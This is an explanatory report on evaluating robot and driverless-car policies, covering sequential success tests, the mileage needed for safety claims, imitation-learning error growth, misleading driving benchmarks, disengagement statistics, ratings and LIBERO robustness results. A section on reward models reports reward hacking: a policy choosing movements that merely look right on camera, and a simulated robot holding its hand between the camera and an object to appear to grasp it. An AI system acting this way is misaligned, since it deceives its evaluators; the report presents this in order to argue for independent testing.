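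In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials per version, depending on the maximum number set beforehand. In a closer comparison, a policy that put a carrot on a plate succeeded 68% of the time in one setting and 59% in another where distracting objects were more common. STEP had not reached a decision after 100 trials in each setting, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that the maximum would have to be about 500 for it to do so. They report a saving of up to 32% compared with other sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, the slowest of the other sequential tests needed 578, and a fixed-size test would have used 1,500.

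A successor, N-SCORE, works with partial credit, such as the share of subtasks that an arm completes. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies the total by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier trials only. If the new policy is no better, the total does not tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the new policy better can therefore stop when the total reaches 20. With a weight of 0.5, a new policy that always scored 0.8 against 0.4 would multiply the total by 1.2 each time and reach 20 after 17 pairs.

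In its developers' test on existing results from five simulated tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 rollouts, 70% fewer than the 2,000 used in a fixed-size comparison. On real robots the reduction was smaller, from 500 rollouts to 286. Most of the reduction seems to come from the richer scores rather than N-SCORE itself, since an older sequential method given the same scores needed 604 rollouts in simulation and only 260 on real robots.

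Partial credit also changes what a test measures. In an apple-cutting task, partial-credit scores separated the two policies after 29 trials each, but 50 trials each were not enough to show a difference in completed tasks. An arm that carries a glass almost to the shelf and then drops it earns a high partial score, so supporting a safety claim about dropped glasses still requires counting the drops.

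### Rare harm

The 3/n rule becomes daunting when the failure is a death. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, used it to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Treating each mile as one trial, the required distance without a death is

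n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years. Fleets such as Waymo's have since grown far beyond 100 cars, and 2,500 cars on the same schedule would need six months. By the same rule, showing that a system meets the EU's stricter criterion of one death per ten million hours would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.2 billion kilometres.

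Even these distances are minimums, because they allow no deaths. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of finishing without one. After one death, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also estimated that showing a fleet to be 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, would take about 11 billion miles. Less serious events are much easier to measure because they are more frequent. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. But a low rate of minor crashes does not establish a low rate of deaths, since the two may have different causes.

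*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's calculations, and similar ones from two companies, for using a normal approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it matters little for the 11 billion, where the expected number of deaths is close to 100. It is serious for much safer cars. RAND's simpler comparison formula, which aims for only 50% power, implies that about 31 million miles would be enough to show that a fleet 90% safer than human drivers is superior, although even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

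The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In 2024 it was 1.20, which would reduce the failure-free distance required to 250 million miles.

### When the assumptions fail

All these formulas treat trials as independent, but robot trials often resemble one another. In *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark in which general AI models control robots, the testers reran failed attempts, each with a fresh copy of the model. With Opus 5.5, paired reruns ended the same way in 54 of 60 cases. *LEAF* rightly presents this as good reproducibility, but it also means that a repeat adds little information. If a tester repeats each situation m times and the results have a correlation of ρ, then n trials give only about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred rollouts from ten cup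 positions, with ten repeats each and a correlation of 0.8, are equivalent to about 12 independent trials. The towel-folding comparison has a similar weakness. It used five starting arrangements ten times each, so it supports a conclusion about those five arrangements more strongly than one about towels in general.

A single car crash can kill several people, so RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, according to the blog Driverless Future. On the blog's figures, this correction lowers the rate for human drivers by about 8% and raises the required distance to roughly 300 million miles. Consecutive decisions by the same car in the same traffic are also related, and Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence "only approximate, at best". An assessor who doubts independence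 can include that doubt in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) does this by treating the dependence between tests as another source of uncertainty.

The formulas also assume that the test has the same mix of conditions as later use. Suppose an arm drops 1% of dry cups and 20% of wet ones. In a test where 5% of the cups are wet, it fails about 2% of the time. In a kitchen where 30% are wet, it fails 6.7% of the time, although the arm and the list of conditions are the same. More trials would only measure the 2% more precisely. Deliberately testing difficult cases, for example by searching for them in simulation, is a good way to find faults, but the resulting failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate in the kitchen unless the tester knows how common each case is there.

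Testers must count results honestly, which can be difficult. If a tester records 20 successes in 20 trials after discarding two failures as "camera problems", the lower bound is 83.2%. With the two failures included, it is 70.8%. Discarding them is legitimate only if the tester set the rule for excluding trials in advance and the camera problem cannot occur in use. The tester can also affect the result more subtly, such as by placing the cup more carefully for a favoured policy.

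Automatic logs can also omit information that assessors need. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or overrides it. The monitor can miss a danger or brake for no reason, and a log that records only the number of errors does not show which kind occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they try to use it cautiously. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so someone has to reconstruct it from the earlier data, usually with a model that may be wrong.

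### Combining tests with earlier evidence

If supporting a safety claim by test driving alone takes hundreds of millions of miles, developers have a reason to include what they knew before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does this with Bayesian statistics, which start from a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only one or two beliefs. Of all the full sets of probabilities that fit those beliefs, they then use the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

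Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car's fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than the human rate. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability is on a rate about equal to the human rate. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the evidence must multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes about 69 million miles without a death. An assessor with 10% confidence starts at 1 to 9, must multiply the odds by 171, and needs 476 million miles. At even odds the figure is about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's.

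Prior evidence therefore reduces the road testing needed only if it is strong. Ninety per cent confidence that a new car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a remarkable claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely without using machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. This seems reasonable for failures that the backup can detect, but it does little when the learned policy and the backup both fail to detect the same pedestrian. The method's benefit is that it makes the assumption explicit, so a regulator can dispute the 90%.

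### Does the old version's record count for the new one?

Developers retrain policies often, and strictly speaking a robot with a retrained policy is a new system with no test record. A small change in weights can alter behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect. Discarding all earlier evidence would be wasteful, but transferring all of it assumes that the new version is no worse, which is usually what is in doubt. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that a reliability claim name the version, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment, and this advice suits robots equally well.

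Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) analyse the common argument that a new version is "thought to be better" in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Suppose the old version is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, its worst-case expected failure rate is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99, or about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt, because the new version could still turn out to fail every time. A modest number of tests would rule out that possibility.

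Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly better, if they reuse the old version's range of plausible failure rates as the starting point for the new one. For example, suppose an old program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 10% of the time. After 100 tests without a failure, the 10% case is almost impossible, and the expected failure rate is about 1 in 375,000. Suppose the new version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 1% of the time. It is clearly an improvement, but after 100 successful tests its expected failure rate is about 1 in 370. This is because an update that removes frequent failures can leave rarer ones, which take more tests to detect.

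In Zhao and colleagues' example of this transfer for cars, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for the 95% claim described above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor began with a 90% belief that the old version was safe, but has only a doubtful link between the new version and the old. In that case, a company that can justify the same 90% belief directly for the new version would need fewer miles if it assessed that version from scratch.

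Evidence also loses value when the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving helps less and less. They leave to future work the case where software and surroundings both change, which companies face when they update their cars while expanding to new cities.

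If a company is 99% confident that each update is no worse than the last, its confidence that the tenth is no worse than the original may be as low as 90%. A fleet of 2,500 cars on RAND's schedule could drive the 19 million miles for one such update in about two weeks. At 80% confidence, the 170 million miles would take nearly four months, and the company may well have released another version by then.

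## How is a robot that learns from people evaluated?

Counting failures can take hundreds of rollouts or millions of miles of driving, so developers look for measures that need less testing. They can compare a policy's predictions with people's demonstrations, count how often people correct the robot, or check how well its behaviour matches people's ratings. Each of these scores can improve without the robot getting better at its job.

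### Prediction error on demonstrations

Developers usually test behaviour cloning on held-out demonstrations, which are recordings kept out of training. The policy predicts the demonstrator's action at each recorded moment, and its error is the average difference between the predicted and actual actions. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared this error with results on a real, inexpensive robot arm that had to pick up a green ball lying near two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, scored 82 trained versions on 25 held-out demonstrations, and ran 930 rollouts.

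Within each kind of policy, training on more demonstrations lowered the error and increased the number of successes. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and it did not predict success at all among policies trained on the same demonstrations. Across kinds of policy, those with lower error succeeded less often. A diffusion policy, which produces a movement by gradually removing random noise, had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. This reversal arose partly because Cowling scored the policies over movements of different lengths.

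In 96% of the diffusion policy's rollouts, the arm never left its resting position. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot detect this failure because the demonstrator always moved. Keeping still even improved the held-out scores slightly, since many recordings began with a pause in which that was the correct prediction. When Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, a change the held-out scores had not predicted. Dim light in the test room also contributed to the failure. In brighter light, the diffusion policies trained with the pauses started moving the arm in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light.

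A policy can rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it, a problem that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named causal confusion in 2019. Suppose a camera inside a car can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that brakes when the light is on will predict recorded braking almost perfectly. Once the policy is driving, nobody presses the pedal first, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake. Held-out recordings cannot reveal the mistake because they contain the same light, but a tester could reveal it by covering the light. Cowling compares the motionless arm to the inertia problem, a known fault in driving policies. Stopped cars in recordings usually stay stopped, so a policy may learn to stay stopped whenever the car is stopped.

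Cowling recommends reporting how often the arm starts moving separately from how often it succeeds once it has started. The SmolVLA and π0.5 policies had almost equal held-out errors at 200 demonstrations, yet succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. The held-out error was therefore a fair guide to how well these policies handled the ball, but not to whether the arm would start moving. These results come from one task in one laboratory, so the percentages may not apply to other robots. The reason for this limitation does apply to them, because no set of successful demonstrations shows what a policy does after its own mistakes.

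### How small errors accumulate

A policy that starts correctly can still fail later, because each error changes what the robot observes next. Suppose the policy has a probability e of departing from the demonstrator's action at each step, measured on the demonstrator's own recordings. One departure can take the robot into a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. Over T steps, the first mistake can happen at any step and spoil up to T steps, so the policy is expected to take at most eT² more bad steps than the demonstrator. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the number does grow this fast in some tasks.

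For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, so a policy that agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time could in principle fail at every step. A more typical bad case is a policy that makes mistakes at this rate and never recovers from the first one. It has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps and averages about 37 bad steps, compared with one for a policy that recovers immediately.

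Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer trains a first policy on demonstrations and lets it act. An expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. The extra cost is then of order uTe, where u is the most a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. In the example, the cost falls from 100 to 1 if u is 1, or to 5 if recovering from a mistake takes five steps.

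The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because DAgger's e is the error in situations that the policy itself reaches, which are often harder than the demonstrator's. The advantage also disappears when mistakes are irreversible. If the arm drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the expert's labels for the following steps help little.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that plain behaviour cloning can do better than eT² suggests. It proved that the gap between the imitator's performance and the demonstrator's grows at most in proportion to T under four conditions. Training must minimise the sum of −log π(A | o), the policy must use the same weights at every step, the policy must be flexible enough to represent the demonstrator exactly, and the demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation. Under these conditions,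 DAgger has no general advantage. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator fell no further behind the demonstrator when the task became longer.

Human demonstrators rarely meet the third condition, because people vary their movements. Foster and colleagues found that the cost can still grow with T² when demonstrators are inconsistent, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. They also expect labelling the situations the learner itself gets into to help in practice, for reasons their theory doesn't capture.

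Robot arms and cars raise a further difficulty because a predicted joint angle is always slightly off, whereas a game player can press exactly the right button. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in operation can then be exponentially larger than the error on recordings as T grows. This can happen even if the machine damps out disturbances both by itself and under the demonstrator's control. The imitator may still destabilise it, because the recordings don't contain enough information to determine which responses would keep this particular machine steady.

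If each step enlarges a robot arm's deviation from its course by 5%, a 1-millimetre error grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps. If each step instead shrinks the deviation by 10%, the total never exceeds 1 centimetre, even with a new 1-millimetre error at every step. Held-out error could be the same in both cases. A tester can distinguish them by nudging the arm off course and measuring whether the deviation shrinks.

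The exponential result for stable machines applies only to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation alone, with at most a fixed kind of random noise. It doesn't cover the many current policies that predict chunks of actions. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable without the policy's feedback. An arm whose motors hold whatever position they receive can meet this condition. However, long chunks make the robot slower to react to changes in the scene. For less stable machines, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings show how to return to the path.

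### Driving scores

Driving researchers found that a score they had relied on was misleading. Until about 2023, they commonly ranked policies on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) tested a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. It performed about as well as planners that used such data, and cut the average distance error by about 20%. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that policies given the car's speed, acceleration and heading relied mainly on those and made less use of their sensors.

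A car moving at 10 metres a second will usually be about 30 metres further on after three seconds, so predicting that it will keep its present motion gives a small error on most recordings. The error is large when a child runs into the road, but such moments are too rare to affect the average much. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests as quick and useful when the test data and measures are well chosen. This defence is reasonable, but it does not establish how to tell whether the data and measures are well chosen.

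One way to evaluate a robot that learns from people is to compare open-loop scores with closed-loop ones. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares them using published results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator. Among seven methods, UniAD had the lowest distance error but the second-worst closed-loop score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always came with a better score. The seven pairs they list give −0.14, and neither figure is evidence of a useful relationship between distance error and closed-loop score.

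NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, predicts closed-loop scores better. It checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, while the surrounding traffic moves as recorded. Across eight methods, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score, but the correlation was only 0.45 for its collision component alone, compared with 0.83 for progress. SafeDrive, the method with the best collision result, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A closed-loop driving score is therefore not a measure of safety. Under one version of the rules, each infraction for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.7 and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, so two slow-driving infractions (0.49) lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

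Closed-loop tests can also credit a policy for steering it did not choose. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaced a policy's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. Without this replacement, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of another policy, VAD, barely changed. A baseline that ignored all its sensors and drove along the route at a constant 5 metres a second scored 48.57. These figures come from only ten routes, but a test is a poor measure of two well-known policies if a baseline that ignores its sensors nearly matches them. The benchmark's comfort score was also a poor measure, because it mostly reflected how long the car stood still.

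Other recent tests rebuild real streets from recordings, so that the car can leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results in such tests for diffusion policies and related methods, which are now common. *TerraTransfer* (2026) reports that a policy trained without expert demonstrations scored 0.490 on one of these tests, HUGSIM, while the best policy trained by imitation scored 0.360. If the surrounding cars only replay their recorded movements, they may drive into a car that has slowed down, and *AETHER* (2026) found that tests with replayed traffic systematically attribute collisions to the tested policy that it did not cause. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, partly addresses this by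 counting at-fault collisions and departures from the road separately. The review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one in which the traffic reacts.

### Counting corrections

When a person supervises a robot in operation, developers often count how many times the person intervenes. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or other concern. In 2019 Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise averaged 12,221, but the companies themselves questioned the value of the data (Claims Journal, 2020).

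A hypothetical fleet drives 100,000 test miles a year, half in a city, where there are four risky moments per 1,000 miles, and half in suburbs, where there is one per 1,000 miles. Safety drivers intervene in 80% of these moments. The next year, the distance driven per intervention doubles. The table shows three changes that would each produce this result.

| Situation | Risky moments | Interventions | Miles per intervention | Risky moments without intervention |
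|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 250 | 200 | 500 | 50 |
| The policy improves and causes half as many risky moments | 125 | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Safety drivers relax and step in at 40% of risky moments | 250 | 100 | 1,000 | 150 |
| City driving falls from 50,000 miles to about 8,300 | 125 | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |

Only the first change improves the policy. If the drivers relax, they leave three times as many risky moments uncorrected, yet the published figure improves by the same amount. If the routes become easier, the risk returns to its old level when the fleet goes back to the city.

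A worse figure is equally ambiguous. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the state's data to show that Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025 but would have had about 77 at the 2024 rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The policy may have become worse, but Nuro is also a partner in a planned Uber robotaxi service and may have prepared for it by testing harder routes or telling its drivers to step in sooner.

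The reports also cover a different mix of driving each year. The Robot Report gives 9.07 million test miles for the year to November 2023, 3.27 million of them without a safety driver, and notes that the companies supply the data themselves. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) puts the following year's total at 4.50 million, with only 0.55 million driverless. The California DMV (2026) reports that the total then rose above 9 million again. These totals cover only cars with testing permits, so a company's most capable cars can drop out of the statistics when they enter commercial service.

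A better comparison would run the old and new policies on the same routes, with a written rule for when drivers should intervene. Reviewers who don't know which policy was driving could then watch the recordings and mark missed and unnecessary interventions. A correction can be wrong, whether a surgeon speaks it during an operation or a remote assistant sends it to a car, so the test should include some incorrect corrections.

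### Do corrections make a robot better?

Corrections are also training data, and are particularly useful because they show what to do in situations that the policy's own actions led to. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested them on real arms in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator gave some demonstrations, watched the arm practise, and took over when it needed help. The policy learned from the demonstrations, the corrections and its own attempts, with a reward for completing the task. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, it succeeded almost every time on tasks that included precise assembly and coordinating two arms. On average, it succeeded twice as often as the methods it was compared with and worked 1.8 times as fast. These results are much better evidence than a falling number of corrections, because they measure completed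 tasks. They don't show how much the corrections alone contributed, since the policy also learned from its rewards.

People cannot correct every mistake a policy might make, so *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) used a simulator instead. The policy practised in a virtual copy of the workspace, and the simulator marked the stage at which each attempt failed. On a real arm, with 50 real demonstrations for each of three tasks, the stronger version succeeded in 84.4% of 90 rollouts under familiar conditions and 72.2% with new lighting, backgrounds and object positions. Its lead over a standard method of learning from rewards was only three rollouts in the first test and four in the second, too few to establish an advantage. A simulator can detect a dropped block, but it misses problems that a human supervisor would catch, such as a movement that frightens the person sitting next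 to the arm.

### Ratings and preferences

Ratings let people judge behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected 4,021 short recordings for Waymo's public dataset. The recordings show situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a road closed by construction or an animal in the lane. At a critical moment in a recording, raters choose three possible five-second paths and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and subtract two points for a violation involving safety, the law or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can subtract more when several faults occur together.

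The Rater Feedback Score then compares a policy's plan with the rated paths. For each path, the plan earns

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where s is the raters' score and d is the plan's distance from the path divided by the distance allowed. At 40 km/h or more, the allowance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways, and d uses whichever direction is worse. A plan 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 has d = 1.2 and earns 6.3. The policy receives its best result among the three paths, averaged over the positions at three and five seconds, and never less than 4.

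This score corrects an unfairness in distance error, since a sensible plan can earn full marks without copying the recorded driver. Among 19 submitted policies, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two measures. The score still has serious limits as evidence of safety. A plan within a metre of the best path earns full marks even if there is a cyclist in that metre. An odd but harmless plan can get the same minimum score of 4 as one that hits somebody. The test is also still open-loop, so the car never carries out its plan.

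Developers can also train a policy on the score itself. Poutine was trained this way and reached 7.986, while AutoVLA was trained to reduce distance error and reached 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of reward, but the two policies also used different driving data. Guan and colleagues warn that policies trained on such scores may overfit to the scores' thresholds. The gaps between leading methods are also often tiny. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists two methods at 7.84 and 7.856.

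Many people find it easier to choose the better of two attempts than to rate an attempt with a number. A developer can use such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each attempt a score r so that people prefer A to B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. The usual test is how often the model gives the higher score to the attempt people preferred, measured on held-out comparisons. Developers can learn little from this test about what happens when a policy trains to maximise the score.

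Suppose the cup arm can make 1,000 movements, and the reward model scores 990 of them perfectly but greatly overrates the other ten, which leave the cup balanced on the shelf's edge but look fine on camera. A random pair has about a 2% chance of including one of the ten, so the model ranks at least 98% of pairs correctly. A policy that picks the movement with the highest score will still choose one of those ten every time. In 2017, OpenAI described a real example in which a simulated robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

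The optimised policy therefore needs its own test, with new raters who see the movements from several angles and with measures that the reward model never used, such as breakages or contact force. Repeating this test during training helps to find the point where the behaviour starts to get worse even though the learned score keeps rising.

### When the people differ

Disagreement among raters limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If any two raters agree on 75% of comparisons, and all the comparisons are equally hard, each rater sides with the majority about 85% of the time. A model that always matched the majority would therefore score only about 85% against a single rater. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, but some reflects real differences in what people want. A passenger may prefer a car that moves off promptly, while someone on the crossing prefers one that waits.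 Averaging their ratings hides this conflict, so it makes sense to report results for each group as well. Guan and colleagues add that ratings depend on the raters' instructions. Under Waymo's scheme, for example, needless braking together with inefficiency lowers the score as much as one safety violation, unless the rater decides to subtract more.

Simulated raters are cheaper and more consistent than human raters, but they are not necessarily accurate. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) compared a language model's marks for written answers about driving situations with the average marks of three researchers. The correlation was 0.8, and the marks differed by an average of 1.22 points out of 10. This is good enough to sort many answers roughly, but the comparison did not test whether a simulated rater can judge a robot's movements. If a simulated rater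 consistently overlooks one kind of danger, collecting more ratings from it won't correct the error.

When demonstrators act differently, the policy with the lower prediction error can be the more dangerous one. Suppose a jug stands in the arm's way, and half the demonstrators pass 20 centimetres to its left and the other half pass the same distance to its right. A policy that aims for the middle hits the jug, yet its average squared error is only 400 square centimetres, because it is always 20 centimetres from the recorded path. A policy that randomly picks a side avoids the jug but has an average squared error of 800, because it is exactly right half the time and 40 centimetres off the other half.

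The demonstrator's skill also matters, because the theoretical bounds only compare a policy with its demonstrator. A perfect copy of someone who drops one cup in 20 will also drop one in 20. Training on demonstrations of many tasks adds variety but not necessarily skill. Flawless demonstrations are not always the best data, because an expert who makes no mistakes doesn't show the robot how to recover from them. A developer can check for dependence on particular people by holding out all the recordings of one demonstrator at a time, and by measuring each demonstrator's own success rate on the test task.

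## What do tests of dexterous robot arms show?

A robot arm is easier to test than a car because a rollout takes minutes and a failure usually means a dropped object. Laboratories can therefore give the policy a task and see whether it succeeds, a direct test that prediction errors and ratings only approximate.

### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

Evaluations usually start with LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which an arm with a two-finger gripper does tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Researchers typically compare policies on 40 tasks in four sets. The scenes closely resemble those in the training demonstrations, and leading policies now succeed in more than 95% of rollouts.

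Two benchmarks from 2025 tested policies under changed conditions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues varied seven factors, including the camera's position, the arm's starting posture, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and the policies were especially sensitive to the camera's position and the arm's starting posture. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but further tests suggested that the policies were largely ignoring it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and policies that had scored above 90% fell to as low as 0%.

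*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from October 2026, tests 17 policies on eight of the tasks. It applies 22 static shifts (set before the task starts) and 20 runtime shifts (introduced during the task). The static shifts lowered success rates by about 32 percentage points on average, and the runtime shifts by 26.5. Both averages include some shifts that barely affect success and others that make almost every policy fail. The table gives success rates for five of the policies, averaged over the four sets of tasks.

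| Policy | Standard conditions | New scene colours or lighting | New table texture | Camera moved beforehand | Target moved during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 15.4% | 5.4% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 92.7% | 88.3% | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 38.3% | 21.7% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 6.3% | 52.5% |

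Timing mattered even more than the camera. When the testers added a fixed delay or changed how often the arm received commands, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of rollouts. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, succeeded in 71.7% and 86.7%. A photograph of the scene does not show such a delay, so a developer who varies only the camera images would miss its effect.

The ranking of policies can also change between standard and shifted conditions. FastWAM is a world-action model, a policy that learns to predict future images as well as movements. Under standard conditions it beat π0.5, a VLA, by 97.8% to 93.3%. Under runtime shifts π0.5 led by 73.8% to 70.1%, and under static shifts by 66.7% to 55.9%. Much of the static gap comes from noise, blur and similar faults in the camera picture, under which π0.5 succeeded in about 92% of rollouts and FastWAM in about 10%. The runtime gap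 is small and rests on only eight tasks, so it is weak evidence that π0.5 copes better in general, though it is good evidence that a four-point lead on the standard test does not guarantee a lead once conditions change.

Training on varied conditions helps mainly with the kinds of variation in the training data. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on data from *LIBERO-Plus* had almost the same average scores on the newer benchmark as a version trained only on the original tasks (59.2% and 59.3% under static shifts, 63.8% and 64.3% under runtime shifts). In a separate experiment, the benchmark's developers trained π0.5 on five kinds of shift and tested it on the same kinds in other tasks. Success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. The retrained policy succeeded in 96.3% of rollouts with an obstacle in the arm's path, where nearly all policies had failed, but in only 20.8% of those with a moved camera.

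*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports that robustness to single shifts disappears when the shifts are combined. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of rollouts with a changed container opening and 92.5% with a recoloured object, but in only 12.5% with both changes. If the two changes caused failures independently, about 65% would have succeeded. However, all five policies in this experiment scored between 9% and 13%, close to one task in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy.

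### Do the policies use what they see?

To find out whether policies respond to a change during the task, the benchmark's developers briefly froze the camera images just before it happened. They compared success with live and frozen images, both with the disturbance (S₁) and without it (S₀), and defined the feedback gain as

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen).

The gain is the benefit of live images under a disturbance minus their benefit without one, so a negative value is easy to misread. Without a disturbance, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of rollouts with live images and 45.6% with frozen ones, a benefit of 51.5 points. When the target moved, it succeeded in 5.4% with live images and never with frozen ones. The gain is therefore 5.4 − 51.5, or −46.1 points, even though live images helped in both cases. The benefit was small when the target moved because the policy failed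 almost every time anyway.

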